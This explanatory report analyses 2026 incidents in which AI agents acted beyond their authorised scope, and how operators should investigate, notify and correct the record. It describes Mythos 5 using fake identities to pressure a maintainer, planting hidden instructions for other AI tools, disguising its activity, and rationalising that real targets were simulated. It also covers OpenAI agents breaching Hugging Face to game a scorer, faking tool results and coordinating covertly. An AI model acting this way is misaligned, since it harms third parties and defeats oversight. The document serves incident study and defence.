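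These figures are not forecasts. Anthropic chose the starting point because the original model stopped there, when it could see evidence of a real company, and later windows might contain no such evidence. The chance of stopping could also fall as the model becomes more committed to its attack, or rise if it comes across something new. And a real run can reach its token budget first. Even the optimistic figure offers the company little protection, since it leaves a 57% chance that the attack is still going after 100 more actions.

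### What made other models stop

Anthropic also had eight other models continue the research model's transcript from action 1,238. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, stopped in about 14% of replays, and Mythos 5 stopped in under 1%. The other six never stopped. Because another model had begun the attack, these rates don't show how often the eight models would have got into that position by themselves.

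In Mythos 5's own transcript, Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope.

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

After a few turns of its own activity, the model failed to follow the instruction more than half the time. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. An operator could have the harness repeat the limits with every tool result, but even the most recent reminder failed in one replay out of ten, so reminders can't replace a monitor that enforces the limits.

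Signs that the internet was real had much less effect on Mythos 5. When Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to publishing its malicious package, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays. Responders therefore shouldn't expect Mythos 5 to stop soon after it writes that its target may be real.

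Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, and what mattered to it was permission.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 went on using the real site | Replays with changes, scans or attempts to bypass logins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
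| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

An affected organization can apply the third result by putting such a notice on its own systems, which takes very little effort. The notice makes an agent's conduct easier to interpret afterward, because an agent that has seen it and continues can't have assumed that nobody objected. It won't stop a human attacker and may not stop other models.

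### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On the morning of July 28, 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source software project on GitHub.

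AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were in one of its 35 runs.

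AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas in the Anthropic incidents access had been left open by mistake. AISI also had the model developers' safeguards against hacking switched off to measure what the models could do. The agents' instructions did not forbid using the internet to target people. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible within the set limits, but agents also exceeded those limits in runs where they had what they needed to solve it.

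In the most serious run, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept), created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

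AISI's staff ended the activity by terminating all the runs and isolating the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. The maintainer's refusal had kept the malicious code out of the project, but it didn't stop the agent. The published account contains no sign that the agent was about to stop by itself.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, then announced on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

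### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They restarted the run just before it submitted its malicious code and gave it a compaction summary of its work so far, after correcting wording such as "personas", which the original summary had used for real people.

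They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the model was on the live internet, that the attack would affect real people, and that the accounts were outside the authorized targets. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. But when it was asked directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

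When the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack to the summary, the model continued in three of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The three cases are somewhat less alarming because the edited summary still listed the attack among possible next steps, which made the notes contradictory, and because a real limit would normally come from the operator or user. But the model never stopped when given the summary with 16 clarifications, which also placed the accounts out of scope.

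The researchers counted an attack as continuing even if the model only prepared for it, so these rates shouldn't be read as rates of completed attacks. They also found that when models stopped, they typically did not undo Mythos 5's earlier actions against the maintainer. Responders should therefore check for anything left to remove, even if they are sure that an agent changed course.

Five other models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and actions still clearly differed in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but differed little or not at all in the other three. A newer model, Opus 5.5, didn't attack in these replays.

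To test whether the behavior was limited to this transcript, the researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone unrelated to its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The models also gave different reasons for not going ahead with the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that it was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's clean record is therefore only weak evidence that it would hold back if an attack were easy. Responders reading a real transcript should also check why the agent stopped, because an agent that stopped only because it couldn't create an account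 has not changed course.

### Models that suspect a test

A replay can give misleading results if the model notices that the situation isn't real. The model may be more willing to attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated, which would make the measured attack rate too high, or it may behave unusually well because it thinks someone is testing its conduct, which would make the rate too low.

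In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of the 100-scenario runs that its tool results were fabricated. This makes its 32% result hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident for the same reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised it far more often.

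XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the newer models' behavior. Anthropic credited changes in training in its September assessment, and it has some experimental support. It gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. That version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is fairly good evidence that training helps, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the extra exercises could also have made the model quicker to suspect a test. AISI says it can't separate the two explanations.

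Anthropic's own simulations, which reproduced behavior from its incidents and AISI's, have a related problem. Anthropic ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The two newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment. Their argument is persuasive for Mythos 5, which had also said that the real internet was simulated, but weaker for a model that has never made that mistake outside a test.

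### How far to trust a model's reasons

The research model's transcript clearly explains why it stopped, and the replays support that explanation, but investigators can't count on the two agreeing in other cases. Anthropic acknowledges that models don't always write down all their thinking, citing its own evaluations and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which an earlier Anthropic model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but left this out of its written reasoning.

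A model can also write down reasons that don't support its conclusion. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in 90% of its answers as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues cataloged 15 kinds of invalid argument from the models they tested, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had been honestly confused, they would probably have made some mistakes in the other direction.

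The bias grew during the attack. The longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated. An AI grader found that the new tool results were evidence against this claim in 18 of 25 replays and supported it in only one. This is good evidence that the model's commitment to the attack influenced its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model knew its arguments were bad.

Investigators also need to know whether they are reading the model's reasoning or a summary of it. In AISI's replays with summarized reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts contained text refusing to continue, depending on the model. The researchers think these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. The original incident's transcript also contained such a refusal. A responder who mistakes one for the agent's decision could record a change of course that never happened,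 so the agent's next actions are better evidence of whether it changed course.

An investigator can cut the transcript off at some point and insert a question, which can bring out things the model didn't write during its run. But the answers depend heavily on the question's wording. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replies that it had authorization to access the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it didn't cover one. The research model also admitted some bias in every reply, after a question that laid out the case against it. Models often agree with pointed questions, so such admissions are weak evidence of what the model thought during the run.

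A model's answers about what it would do are also unreliable. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. The answer was no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those the model continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Mythos 5's answers also depended on the stated audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and in 27% of replies that Anthropic described as private notes.

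Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, using a tool that translates them into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. This may mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Some other descriptions were of the model building a justification for continuing, which could simply reflect the text it was writing at the time.

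Replays don't depend on a model's account of itself, so they are the best evidence of whether it would stop again. Their main weakness is that the model starts with its earlier harmful steps already taken, and the momentum effect suggests that these alone can keep it going. Starting a new run avoids this, but the new run may never reach the same decision. Another weakness is automated grading. Anthropic's staff read the outputs that their graders flagged but couldn't check everything. AISI used Opus 5 to simulate the environment and grade the results, and Opus 5 was also one of the models tested. A second grader from another company, with people checking a random sample of its decisions, would make the results more reliable.

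## Notifying affected parties, correcting the record and independent review

Replays and transcript reviews can take months, but a company whose password an agent has stolen needs to know the same day. An operator therefore has to report an intrusion before fully understanding it, and correct the report later.

### What to say at each stage

The operator should send the first notice as soon as it has good reason to think its agent entered someone's systems. The notice should contain what the recipient can act on: the systems involved, the times in UTC, the addresses the agent used, the credentials it saw and a person to call. The operator can identify a key by its name or last few characters instead of sending the key itself. The notice should also ask the recipient to keep its logs, because they may be due for routine deletion within days.

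The first notice doesn't need to explain the agent's behavior. The recipient can revoke a key without that explanation, and early explanations often turn out to be wrong.

Once both sides have compared their records, a second notice can describe what the agent read or changed and who holds copies. The public report usually comes after that, unless other people need to protect themselves sooner. Each finding should carry one of these labels:

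- Confirmed: two independent records agree, or one record leaves no reasonable alternative.
- Likely: one reliable record supports it, or several indirect signs do.
- Unknown: the records can't settle it, or nobody has searched them yet.

A finding labeled "unknown" should list the records searched and the period they cover. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the logs never existed or nobody has checked them yet.

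### A model statement

Suppose that an AI developer's test agent got into a retailer's customer support system. The developer could write:

> On May 4, an AI agent that we were testing entered the retailer's customer support system without permission. We told the retailer on May 6. Our transcript and the retailer's application log both show that the agent logged in with an employee's password at 14:10 UTC and read 12 support tickets. We don't know whether it opened any attachments, because the system does not log this. The text of the 12 tickets left the retailer's control, because our transcript contains it. Probably no copy went anywhere else, since our network logs for the whole run show no connection to any other outside address. The activity stopped at 15:02 UTC because the run reached its token budget while the agent was still using the system. The password kept working until the retailer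 revoked it on May 6. We don't know whether the agent would have stopped by itself, because we have not tested this.

A shorter statement might say only that the activity had ended and that the developer had no evidence of misuse. Both claims could be true, but readers would not learn that nobody had stopped the agent or that its password worked for two more days.

### How long notification took

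| Case | When it happened | When the operator found it | When the operator told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 27 for two organizations; later for the third |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | July 20 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Not published | October 7 |

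Anthropic sent its notices on July 27, four days after it began its review. The two organizations it reached had not detected the unauthorized access. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on July 30, but it had notified all affected parties by September 9.

Anthropic had identified all three incidents by Friday, and some of the credentials its models took might still have worked over the weekend. A short notice on Friday would have been better, although four days is quick for such a large review. If an organization doesn't answer, the operator can ask that organization's hosting provider or the national cyber response agency to pass on a message.

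Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, considers "Who knew, and when?" the question most likely to matter after an incident. Hugging Face detected its intruder a week before OpenAI knew whose it was, contrary to the firm's claim that the affected companies failed to identify the activity in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI knew. Slow attribution can therefore lead police to waste time looking for a human attacker when there isn't one.

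The firm also advises companies to require notice of such incidents in their contracts with AI providers and test vendors. This would help those providers' customers, but other affected companies may have no contract with anyone involved. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a company because its domain matched a fictional name.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

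The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. In a statement, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also reports their complaint that Anthropic took months to inform them. Police officials later met with Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

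*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 9, groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or got around restrictions on data. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its cybersecurity incidents. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It left out the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

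That is a fair assessment of the harm from the tip, but the harm was limited largely because the spam filter caught it. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone warned them. The case also falls outside most definitions of a break-in, because anyone could use the form. An operator that notifies people only about unauthorized access would not have notified anyone in this case, so its policy should also cover false information that someone might act on.

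Anthropic hasn't said when it found the submission. If it was in July, the company waited far too long to tell the police. If Anthropic didn't find it until October, it told them promptly but its monitoring was slow. Publishing the date would show whether monitoring or notification needs fixing.

### Legal deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, but lawmakers wrote most of them with other kinds of events in mind.

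| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | The organization responsible for personal data, to a data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach |
| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A public company, to investors | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
| California's SB 53 | A developer of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
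| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay after a serious incident |

The GDPR applies most clearly because it defines a personal data breach to include unauthorized access, so an agent that only reads customer records can cause one. The affected organization must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organization must also tell the people concerned. A company under the GDPR that learned on the morning of July 27 that an agent had read its European customers' records would have had until the morning of July 30 to report, probably before it had finished investigating. It could have reported what it knew by then and added the rest later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline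 to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so responders should check which version is in force.

The operator may also have duties under the GDPR, because its transcripts now contain the data. Those duties are less certain and depend partly on where the operator and the people concerned are located.

California's general data breach law applies to the unauthorized acquisition of certain kinds of personal information, and acquisition sounds narrower than access. The difference may matter little with an agent, because the harness normally saves what the agent reads, so the operator would find it hard to argue that nobody acquired the data.

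The securities rule applies only to public companies, and only if an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A public company whose systems an agent entered might have to report, but the agent's operator might not, even if it is also public, because the rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and information. An operator whose agents also took over its own servers, as OpenAI's did, would come closer to meeting the rule's definition.

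SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, probably doesn't cover most of these intrusions. The critical safety incidents it defines mainly involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents faked tool results to fool an automatic scorer. Lawyers could argue over whether a scorer counts as monitoring and whether the deception showed a large enough increase in the risk of catastrophe.

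The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a break-in that exposes personal data might count. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover an internal prototype. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

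None of these four rules directly requires an operator to tell an unrelated company that the operator's agent broke into its systems, so an operator could meet every deadline in the table without informing that company.

### How Anthropic's account changed

On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said that the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable.

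On September 9, after the replays and a closer reading of the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. They had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and they had pursued their task recklessly. The company said it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis.

Anthropic didn't need to decide early what the models believed in order to disclose quickly. Most of the basic facts in the July report proved correct, though it left some out, such as Opus 4.7's deletion of records. If Anthropic had published those facts and marked the cause as unknown, it would have had much less to retract.

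The September assessment also contained two new mistakes. It listed the malicious package as having been on PyPI for about 90 minutes and the internal research model as having penetrated several neighboring systems. The next day, Anthropic corrected these to less than an hour and one system. The July report had already given roughly one hour and one compromised application, so comparing the draft with that report would have caught both errors.

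Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second version because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior, although it hasn't found a single root cause.

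Anthropic's statement that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions is easy to take out of context, because it covers only the four incidents in the assessment. The assessment explicitly excluded the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic published a separate assessment of that case on October 23.

The July report still contains the original explanation. Its only update note, from August 3, corrects the name of the test in OpenAI's incident. Someone who finds that report through a search engine could accept a conclusion that Anthropic has abandoned. A dated correction at the top of the old page, with a link to the new one, would prevent this.

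### How OpenAI's account changed

| Date | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| July 21 | Its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions |
| July 28 | The models had also used accounts on four other services |
| August 5 | Its agents had coordinated through a message board |
| August 26 | It had missed early signs and learned of the break-in about a week late |

The first post referred to "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI explained that this was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. This matters because readers of the first post could have expected the model to be released soon.

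The July 21 post also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's July 19 alert concerned new activity on its own network, but the statement came right after a description of how a model had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught that attack itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

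OpenAI's explanation of the motive needed a larger correction. In July, the company said all the evidence suggested that the models were focused on finding a solution to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up their main message board, more than two days before the attack began. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate.

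This changes where Hugging Face should look for signs of access. Agents studying a scorer would be interested in source code and internal discussions, as well as the solution files that agents looking for answers would search for. OpenAI's July post still contains the original explanation, with no correction.

The August report also included more detail about the conditions that led to the attack. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a very large token budget and a task that might be impossible. The hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of those discussed on the message board.

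Forlini points out that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave its agents, and OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the real agent messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference. The missing prompt is the more serious omission, because outsiders need it to judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly limited agents to one intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

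### What reviewers saw at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read transcripts with the models' full chains of thought and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models.

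The reviewers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. The review didn't cover the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. It also didn't examine how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

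OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. It limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty in the published report, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report.

The reviewers also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. Many agents' transcripts ended early on July 12, across two batches that had started at different times, and the reviewers don't know why. The remaining transcripts support Hugging Face's account that it cut the agents off on July 13. The attack therefore probably shrank before the containment took full effect, although some transcripts may have ended before the runs did.

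A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making such access mandatory after severe incidents.

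The criticism of the scope is fair, because OpenAI's handling of the early warnings was one of the most important parts of the incident and the reviewers couldn't assess it. But the reviewers did contradict OpenAI on the motive, and OpenAI expanded their access when they said their first set of transcripts was incomplete. Wijk and colleagues call the review an excellent precedent. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Compulsory access would remove much of that pressure.

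### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic was already discussing a review with METR when it published its July report. It was still planning the review on August 31, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and announced a signed agreement with METR on September 9. The review covers all four incidents, including the January intrusion, which Anthropic has studied in less depth.

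| | Review at OpenAI | Investigation at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, from dates that OpenAI chose | Wide-ranging access, including outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees may share confidential information |
| Main model | No access | Access to sample from the relevant models, under the plan Anthropic described in July |
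| Findings | Published August 26 | Apparently none published by early December |

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on November 4. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary, so the lack of a published report may mean the work is continuing.

In October, METR published a different review of Anthropic that readers could mistake for this one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and had none of the wider access in the September agreement. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the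 claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
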